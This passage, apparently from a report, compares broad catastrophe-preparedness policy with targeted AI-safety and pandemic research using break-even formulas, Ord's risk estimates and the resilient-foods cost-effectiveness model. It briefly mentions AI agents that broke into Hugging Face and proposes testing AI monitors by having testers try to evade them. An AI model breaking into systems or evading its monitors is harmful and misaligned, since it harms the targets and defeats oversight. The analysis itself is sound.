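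The institute also uses a demanding definition, under which AI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. A system could complete a year-long programming project and still fail that test because it was mediocre at legal work. The two forecasts therefore differ less than their dates suggest, though probably still by a lot. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

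Neither forecast gives the date of a catastrophe, which could happen before AGI arrives. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were far from meeting the institute's definition of AGI, and a terrorist could benefit from an AI system with a great deal of knowledge about viruses and none about law. AGI might also arrive without causing a catastrophe. Ord argues in *Broad Timelines* that there isn't enough evidence for anyone to know when AI will begin to transform the world.

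This uncertainty affects how to compare measures with different lead times. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the main danger arrives within two years, a 30% chance that it arrives in two to seven years, and a 60% chance that it arrives later or never. A measure that takes two years to prepare has a 90% chance of being ready in time, and one that takes seven years has a 60% chance. The slower measure must be 1.5 times as effective to have the same expected benefit. If the three probabilities are instead 40%, 40% and 20%, the chances of being ready in time fall to 60% and 20%, and the slower measure must be three times as effective.

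Short timelines therefore favour existing institutions and techniques that are ready to use. In policy, a government can give an energy regulator the power to inspect AI agents much sooner than it can set up and staff a new AI agency. It can add an AI scenario to next year's emergency exercise more easily than negotiate a treaty. In research, engineers can strengthen the isolation of test environments now, while a way to prove that an advanced model is safe may take many years. For pandemics, a government can buy masks this winter, but a vaccine against a whole family of viruses may need decades of research.

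A measure that is ready now may not be good enough. Better isolation might stop this year's AI agents but fail against much more capable ones. If only a new institution or scientific discovery would work against the main threat, even a small chance of having it in time can be worth paying for. A large funder can support both fast and slow measures, as Ord's uncertainty about dates would suggest, but an individual usually has to pick one.

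### Skills, access and automation

*Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice* records Ord's advice that individuals and small groups are likely to do best by concentrating on a single risk. It also raises two objections. Risks might differ so much in importance that people should spend years retraining to work on a bigger one. Or personal fit might matter less than Ord thinks, because every risk needs many kinds of work and most people could find something they are good at.

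Retraining is worth less when little useful time remains. If a person has H years left before her work stops mattering and spends s of them retraining, the new work has to be more than H/(H − s) times as valuable per year as the old. For two years of retraining, that threshold is 1.25 times if she has ten years left and twice if she has four. A machine-learning researcher who expects a crisis soon should therefore hesitate to retrain as an emergency planner unless she thinks planning is much more valuable.

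Some career changes are quicker. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* describes shortages of expertise in the institutions that handle AI policy and reports that a record 74 people took part in the organisation's full-time, three-month fellowships that year. For someone with four years left, the new work needs to be only about 7% more valuable to make up for three months spent training. A fellowship doesn't turn a programmer into an experienced official, but someone who understands AI models and can explain them to a minister may be rarer than a good programmer or a good official. Such a person would mostly work on AI policy, which is narrower than catastrophe planning.

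Political access is even harder to buy. An adviser who helps write a ministry's budget may be able to add a catastrophe exercise in an afternoon, while an outside campaigner could spend a year asking for one. Access can disappear after an election, so someone who has it should probably use it soon. People without political contacts should be cautious about estimates based on what insiders have achieved.

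US tax law heavily taxes private foundations that give money specifically for lobbying, but not individuals who do the same. An individual may therefore be able to fund a lobbying campaign that a much richer foundation can't. Lobbying and other policy work needn't be expensive. Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Risks Fund* lists three grants from October 2026 of $70,000 to $100,000 each, including one for dialogues on the risks of combining AI with nuclear weapons. The Alignment Project's smallest grants are of a similar size, so a donor with that much to give can fund either policy work or research.

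Automation could change these answers within a few years. Suppose a technical project would take a team three years if it started today, but AI systems could do it in six months if it started two years from now. The team would finish six months sooner by waiting, and it could spend the two years on work that AI won't speed up as much, such as winning officials' trust, persuading a legislature to vote, or stocking warehouses with food.

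Waiting for AI to do the research is risky because the systems capable of it may be the ones people need protection from, so some research has to come first. Automation also works best where results are easy to measure, as in Chen and colleagues' experiments on known alignment failures. As AI produces more vague or misleading results, researchers who can judge them may become more valuable, and those who mainly run routine experiments less so. As automated research gets cheaper, money for computing could soon buy work that now requires scarce specialists, and funders may make better use of their next grant by paying those specialists to check the results.

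## How the two options are compared in numbers

A catastrophe plan and an AI test affect different risks, so a funder needs a common measure to compare them. Baum (2015), in *What Are the Best Ways to Prevent Global Catastrophe?*, proposes judging every action by how much it reduces total global catastrophic risk, and at what cost. A funder can then compare a policy that lowers many risks slightly with a project that lowers one risk a lot.

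### The break-even rule

Suppose the policy and the research cost the same. The policy cuts every existential risk by a fraction x, so it removes x × T, where T is the total risk. The research cuts a single risk r by a fraction y, so it removes y × r. The policy does more good when

x × T > y × r

and the research does more good when y is greater than x × T/r.

Toby Ord's 2020 estimates can illustrate the rule. *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020) reports that he put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next 100 years at 1 in 6, with the risk from AI at 1 in 10 and the risk from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30. He based the AI estimate on a 50% chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity and a 20% chance that they then lose control of their future.

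| What the policy cuts by 1% | AI research must cut AI risk by more than | Pandemic research must cut pandemic risk by more than |
|---|---|---|
| Every risk | 1.67% | 5% |
| Every risk except AI | 0.67% | 2% |
| Every risk except engineered pandemics | 1.33% | 4% |

General disaster preparedness does little to stop a hostile AI system, so a food distribution plan is closer to the second row than the first. Ord thinks pandemics are a smaller risk than AI, so pandemic research has to reduce its risk by a larger proportion to do as much good. It may still be the better investment if pandemic risk is easier to reduce.

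The rule is approximate because the total risk is less than the sum of the separate risks. Ord's separate estimates sum to about 19%, which is more than his total of 1 in 6. Part of the gap is rounding. The rest arises because a virus can't destroy a civilisation that AI has already destroyed, and each of Ord's estimates assumes that no other catastrophe comes first, as Shulman and Thornley point out in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* If the risks are independent, the total is 1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)…, with one factor for each risk. With AI at 10% and the total at 1 in 6, all other risks combined must be 7.4%. AI research then has to cut AI risk by 1.72% instead of 1.67%, or by 0.72% instead of 0.67% if the policy doesn't reduce AI risk. For pandemic research, the required cut in pandemic risk rises from 5% to about 5.5%.

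Errors in the estimates matter far more than this. Ord warned that each could easily be three times too high or too low. If AI risk is 3.3% and the other risks stay the same, AI research has to cut it by 3% to beat a 1% cut in every risk. If AI risk is 30%, a cut of 1.22% is enough. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* questions whether even a factor of three is wide enough. It also notes that Ord didn't define exactly what "unaligned AI" includes. If his 1 in 10 covers people who deliberately misuse an obedient AI system, research on making AI obedient can reduce only part of that risk.

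Aird (2020) collected rival estimates in a public database, and those for AI run from 0.05% to 50%. At 50%, AI research needs to cut AI risk by 1.13% to beat the policy. At 0.05%, the required cut is 134%, so even research that eliminated AI risk would do less good than a 1% cut in every risk. The low figure comes from James Fodor, who considered only one way AI could cause a catastrophe and asked readers not to take his numbers very seriously. In *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord argues that the existential risk from climate change has fallen since he wrote *The Precipice* and the risk from nuclear war has risen.

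About a third of Ord's total comes from unforeseen dangers (1 in 30) and dangers he grouped as "other", such as dystopias and nanotechnology (1 in 50). Nobody can do technical research on a danger that nobody has thought of, which seems to favour cross-cutting policy, but only if the policy works against such dangers, and that is hard to check. If it has no effect on either group, it covers a risk of 11.3% instead of 16.7%, and AI research needs to cut AI risk by only 1.13% to do better.

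War between great powers is easier to assess. Wiblin and colleagues report Ord's estimate that such wars contribute more than one percentage point of existential risk over the century, including their effects on other risks. A treaty that removed a tenth of that contribution would lower total existential risk by at least 0.1 percentage points, the same amount as a 1% relative cut in AI risk.

### Cost, success, delay and harm

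Real projects rarely cost the same, and many fail. A fuller version of the rule is

value per dollar = (s × d × R − h) / C

Here R is the reduction in risk if the project works and is ready in time, which is x × T for the policy and y × r for the research. The formula also uses s, the chance that the project works; d, the share of the risk that still lies ahead when the project is ready; h, the risk that the project itself adds; and C, its cost. The table applies the formula to two invented projects.

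| | Cross-cutting policy | AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction if it works in time | 0.167 points (1% of 1 in 6) | 0.3 points (3% of 1 in 10) |
| Chance of success | 30% | 50% |
| Share of risk still ahead | 90% | 80% |
| Risk added | 0.005 points | 0.02 points |
| Expected net reduction | 0.04 points | 0.10 points |
| Cost | $20 million | $40 million |
| Net reduction per $10 million | 0.02 points | 0.025 points |

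The research looks 1.8 times as good as the policy when judged only by its effect if it works, but it is 1.25 times as good per dollar. If the research speeds up AI development enough to add 0.05 points of risk instead of 0.02, its value falls to 0.0175 points per $10 million and the policy becomes the better choice. The policy could also do harm, for example if officials who have a catastrophe plan become less careful about prevention.

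"Success" has to mean a reduction in risk in both columns. A law that passes but never gets a budget and a technique that works only in the laboratory both count as failures.

### When research and policy need each other

Sometimes neither option achieves anything without the other. Suppose a new monitor can prevent an AI catastrophe only if engineers get it to work and developers adopt it. If the chance that it works is a, and the chance that developers then adopt it is b, the chance of any benefit is a × b.

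Say a and b both start at 20%, so the monitor has a 4% chance of helping. A $10 million research grant would raise a to 40%, and a $10 million campaign for a law would raise b to 40%. Either one alone would raise the chance of helping to 8%, and both together would raise it to 16%. Whichever is funded first adds 4 percentage points, and the second adds 8. A funder who assessed the two separately would therefore expect a combined gain of 8 points, when the actual gain would be 12.

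When the starting chances differ, money is usually better spent on raising the lower one. If a is 80% and b is 10%, raising a by 10 points lifts the chance of a benefit from 8% to 9%, while raising b by 10 points lifts it to 16%. So a country with a proven monitor but no rule requiring it gains most from a rule, while a country with a strict rule but no reliable monitor gains most from research.

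Other measures make each other less valuable. Shulman and Thornley give an example in which there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak leads to an existential catastrophe, so the overall risk is 1%. Paying biologists to do safer research would halve the first chance, and monitoring sewage and waterways for new pathogens would halve the second. Either measure alone would reduce the risk by half a percentage point, but adding the other would reduce it by only another quarter of a point.

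### Resilient foods against AI safety

*Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2022) is the most detailed attempt to compare broad preparedness with AI research in numbers. Resilient foods are those that people could produce with little or no sunlight, such as mushrooms, sugar made from plant fibre, and protein from bacteria that feed on natural gas. They could keep people alive if a nuclear war or a huge volcanic eruption blocked the sun for years.

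Denkenberger and colleagues estimated how much of humanity's long-term potential each dollar would protect. They gave every uncertain input a range of values. A computer then drew 32,000 sets of values from those ranges and calculated the result for each.

The food model has two versions. Denkenberger chose the inputs for the first, taking several from a survey of researchers on global catastrophes. Sandberg chose the inputs for the second. The average values sometimes differ greatly between the two versions.

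| Average input | Survey version | Sandberg's version |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of planning and research | $80 million | $40 million |
| Time the preparation stays useful | 20 years | 75 years |
| Yearly chance of full-scale nuclear war between the US and Russia | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Long-term potential lost in such a war | 42% | 7% |
| Share of that loss that preparation prevents | 30% | 20% |
| Yearly chance that world food production suddenly falls by 10% | 3% | 0.9% |
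| Long-term potential lost after such a fall | 13% | 0.03% |
| Share of that loss that preparation prevents | 30% | 30% |

Multiplying the averages roughly illustrates the calculation. For nuclear war, the survey version gives 0.6% × 20 × 42% × 30%, so preparation protects about 1.5% of humanity's potential. Sandberg's inputs give about 0.5%. The model also deducts a small amount for moral hazard, the possibility that governments build more nuclear weapons if they know people could survive a nuclear winter. This deduction averages 4% in the survey version and 0.4% in Sandberg's.

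Both versions use the same estimates for AI safety. Denkenberger and colleagues assumed that about 500 researchers would be working on AI safety by the time dangerous systems exist, and that doubling this work would prevent about 3% of the bad outcomes. One more researcher costs about $6 million over a career and attracts others to the field, so each one recruited now eventually adds 2.3 researchers. Using these average values, recruiting one person prevents about 0.02% of AI risk.

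| Money for resilient foods | Survey version | Sandberg's version |
|---|---|---|
| The next dollar in 2022 | 400 times as cost-effective as AI safety (98% confidence) | 100 times (99%) |
| The average dollar of about $100 million | 20 times (92%) | 10 times (97%) |
| The 100 millionth dollar | 6 times (84%) | 4 times (93%) |

In their abstract, Denkenberger and colleagues report an overall confidence of about 86% to 99% that resilient foods are more cost-effective, slightly different from the detailed results in the table. These percentages are the share of simulated cases in which resilient foods were more cost-effective. They don't include the possibility that the model itself is wrong, which the researchers say significantly reduces their overall confidence.

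### How much the result depends on its assumptions

Much of resilient foods' advantage comes from comparing a nearly unfunded programme with a well-funded one. Resilient foods had received less than $1 million in direct spending, while the estimate for AI safety applies to money spent after the first $3 billion (also the total for the 500 careers at $6 million each). Denkenberger and colleagues assume that the value of the next dollar is inversely proportional to the money already spent. If AI safety had received only $300 million, its next dollar would be worth ten times as much. The next dollar for food would still be 40 or 10 times as cost-effective as that, depending on the version, but the 100 millionth dollar for food would be less cost-effective than AI safety in both.

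The estimate that doubling AI safety work would prevent 3% of bad outcomes matters just as much. The model gives it a range from 0.1% to 10%, and this part of the model is adapted from earlier, unpublished work. If the true figure were 30%, the 100 millionth dollar spent on food would again do less good than a dollar spent on AI safety. Nobody has measured the true figure. Chen and colleagues' success with automated researchers suggests that extra work can achieve a lot on failures that people can measure, but it is little evidence about failures they can't.

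Denkenberger and colleagues tested how easily their result could be reversed. For the next dollar spent, AI safety came out ahead on average only after they set three inputs to pessimistic values in the survey version and five in Sandberg's version. But they changed only the inputs about food, so the test doesn't show how sensitive the result is to the assumptions about AI.

The average inputs imply an AI risk of about 5% over the century, half of Ord's estimate and far below Ajeya's 20–30%. If the risk were 25%, AI safety would be almost five times as valuable.

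The model assumes that AI and food disasters don't affect each other. But a very capable AI system might destroy humanity or invent much better ways to produce food, and either would make earlier preparation useless. Denkenberger and colleagues acknowledge this. If such a system arrived in 15 years, preparation that Sandberg expects to stay useful for 75 years would provide about a fifth of the benefit. The error could also go the other way, since a nuclear war might prevent anyone from building advanced AI.

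The most doubtful input on the food side is the long-term damage from nuclear war. Shulman and Thornley cite Ord's estimates of a 5% chance of full-scale nuclear war over the century and a 0.1% chance of an existential catastrophe from one, which imply that such a war would have about a 2% chance of destroying humanity's potential. Replacing the 42% in the survey version of the model with 2% would cut the benefit in nuclear wars by a factor of about 20, and replacing the 7% in Sandberg's version would cut it by a factor of 3.5. The figures aren't fully comparable, because the model also counts partial losses and Ord's 0.1% leaves out wars that only make a later catastrophe more likely.

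All four researchers have ties to resilient-foods research, although two have also published on AI safety. Only eight of the 32 people surveyed replied. Two of them co-wrote the paper, and four were affiliated with ALLFED, the resilient-foods organisation that ran the survey. Denkenberger and colleagues acknowledge that this probably biases the answers towards food. They also note that the questions assumed that nuclear war would reduce humanity's potential and that preparation would help. Sandberg's more cautious inputs still favour food, which is somewhat reassuring, but he is also an author.

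Even if the result is right, it applies to one programme, not to cross-cutting policy in general. Resilient foods would help in several disasters, including nuclear war, volcanic eruptions and widespread crop failures, but they wouldn't stop a virus or a hostile AI system. The money would pay for planning, research and development, so a large part of the work is technical research that addresses many risks. The comparison provides some evidence for broad work over narrow work, but hardly any for policy over research. A general catastrophe policy would also include many measures that are less neglected and less useful than the best steps in a food programme. Some of the food programme's best steps are very cheap, such as preparing to tell national leaders about resilient foods during a disaster.

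### What a government should pay

Shulman and Thornley ask whether the US government should spend much more on preventing nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. They apply the cost-benefit analysis that US agencies already use for road safety and pollution. Agencies estimate how much people will pay for a small reduction in their risk of death, and use this to value each life a measure is expected to save.

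Their package would cost less than $400 billion over ten years. They expect it to lower the decade's risk of a disaster that kills at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points. With a world population below 9 billion, such a disaster would kill at least five in nine people, so the package would save at least 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million per life, the Department of Transportation's lowest figure, this is worth $1.27 trillion. Discounted at 7% a year for ten years, the value is $646 billion, well above the package's cost.

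The calculation is conservative. It leaves out people outside the United States and the benefit of preventing smaller disasters. About 80% of the value would go to Americans already alive, so the package would pass a cost-benefit test even if future generations were given no weight. With a higher value per life, a lower discount rate and a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points, Shulman and Thornley calculate a benefit more than 20 times the cost.

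The estimated reduction of 0.1 percentage points is the weak part of the argument. They defend it by asking readers to imagine a large number of possible worlds that fit the evidence, and to consider whether the package would prevent a global catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. It plausibly would, but this is a judgement, and they don't estimate the effect of each measure. On their cautious assumptions, the package breaks even at a reduction of about 0.06 points, so it would be worth buying even if their estimate is somewhat too high.

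The package contains both policy and research, so passing this test doesn't show which should come first. It includes arms-control agreements, stronger enforcement of the ban on biological weapons, prototype vaccines, and research on AI safety and governance. Shulman and Thornley estimate its total cost at about $320 billion, with roughly $300 billion for pandemics and up to $10 billion each for nuclear war and AI.

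A package can also pass a cost-benefit test when most of its spending would fail on its own. Suppose $10 billion for AI lowers the risk by 0.05 points and the other $390 billion lowers it by another 0.05. Each half of the reduction is worth $323 billion, so the whole package passes, but the $390 billion part costs more than it is worth. To rank measures, a government has to estimate the effect of each one separately, after accounting for any that depend on each other.

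The test also doesn't help much when the budget is too small to fund every measure that passes. If one measure produces $2 of benefit per dollar and another produces $20, both pass. A government that can borrow enough should fund both, but a foundation that can afford only one needs to know which has the higher ratio.

### Deaths or the long-term future

The ranking also depends on the goal of the funding. Beckstead (2015), in *The Long-Term Significance of Reducing Global Catastrophic Risks*, distinguishes between minimising expected deaths and maximising humanity's long-term potential. Many measures serve both goals, but some serve one much better than the other.

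Suppose one programme cuts the chance of full-scale nuclear war by a tenth and another cuts AI risk by 2%. With Ord's estimates, and assuming that a nuclear war kills 5 billion people and an AI catastrophe kills all 8 billion, the results are:

| | Nuclear programme | AI programme |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in the chance of the disaster | 0.5 points | 0.2 points |
| Expected deaths prevented | 25 million | 16 million |
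| Reduction in existential risk | 0.01 points | 0.2 points |

The nuclear programme is the better choice for preventing deaths, but the AI programme does 20 times as much to protect the long-term future.

The second conclusion depends on how well civilisation would recover from a nuclear war. The nuclear programme is as good for the long-term future as the AI programme if such a war destroys 40% of humanity's potential on average. Ord's figures imply about 2%, and Sandberg's average was 7%. But the average answer in ALLFED's survey was 42%, which would make the nuclear programme slightly better even for the long-term future.

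Beckstead argues that people shouldn't assume a full recovery from a catastrophe short of extinction. Progress over the past few centuries has no precedent, historians disagree about what caused it, and civilisation has almost no experience of disasters on this scale. A catastrophe could destroy the scientific institutions that recovery depends on or let an authoritarian government take hold. He thinks recovery is more likely than not, but because smaller catastrophes are far more likely than extinction, he considers the total danger each poses to humanity's future roughly similar for most threats. His argument strengthens the long-term case for response and recovery. It is weakest for AI, where he allows that extinction might not be so much less likely than a smaller catastrophe.

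Refuges are well-supplied shelters where a few people could survive and later rebuild. Their value depends especially strongly on the goal, because they would save very few of the people now alive but might prevent extinction. Shulman and Thornley think governments should fund them only as far as citizens are willing to pay for the sake of future generations. If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 a year, that would justify spending about $1.65 billion annually.

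Resilient foods do well on both goals in Denkenberger and colleagues' estimates. Preparing for a 10% fall in food production would cost between $0.20 and $400 per life saved in the present generation, compared with $16 to $12,000 for AI safety. They cite $900 to $7,000 for effective global health programmes. These ranges are very wide, and the AI range relies on the same doubtful assumptions as the main model.

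Shulman and Thornley think the choice of goal matters less for governments than it appears. The best measures against AI and pandemic risk already pass an ordinary cost-benefit test, and further spending would reduce existential risk much less. This is reasonable for a government that can fund every measure that passes, but a donor with one grant to make still has to choose among them.

### What would be most worth measuring

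New information is valuable if it could change a decision. Suppose a policy would do 2 units of good for certain, while a research project has a 25% chance of doing 6 units and otherwise does nothing. The research is worth 1.5 units on average, so a funder should choose the policy. If a cheap pilot could show in advance whether the research will work, she would choose the research a quarter of the time and the policy otherwise, for an average of 3 units. That is 1 unit more than she would get without the pilot, so the pilot is worth up to 1 unit.

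For AI, the most useful number would be how much risk an extra million dollars of research removes. Nobody can observe this directly, but researchers could measure some of the steps between funding and reduced risk. They could give several teams different budgets to improve a monitor, then have independent testers try to evade each version. Extra research is worth much more if doubling a team's budget halves the number of attacks that get through than if it makes no difference. Testers would have to keep some attacks secret, or the teams might improve only on the ones they know. It would also help to know how often a successful technique reaches the companies that need it.

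For cross-cutting policy, governments could hold exercises without warning and measure how quickly people receive food and water when the power and telephone networks are down. Comparing places that received extra planning money with similar places that didn't would show what the money achieved. Officials should include an AI scenario, because the threshold AI research has to meet is 0.67% or 1.67%, depending on how much a general policy lowers AI risk. Advocates could also record in advance how likely they think a law is to pass, get funding and change what officials do, then compare their forecasts with what happens.

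Denkenberger and colleagues want pilot projects to establish what resilient foods cost and how fast factories could increase production. These would be useful, but the survey version of their model is most sensitive to the long-term damage from a 10% fall in food production, and Sandberg's version to the yearly chance of nuclear war. Experiments can't measure either. A survey of many more experts, most of them with no ties to ALLFED, would at least show whether the 42% and 13% reflect a widely held view. Denkenberger and colleagues suggest the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see the group's answers and reasons, and revise their own.
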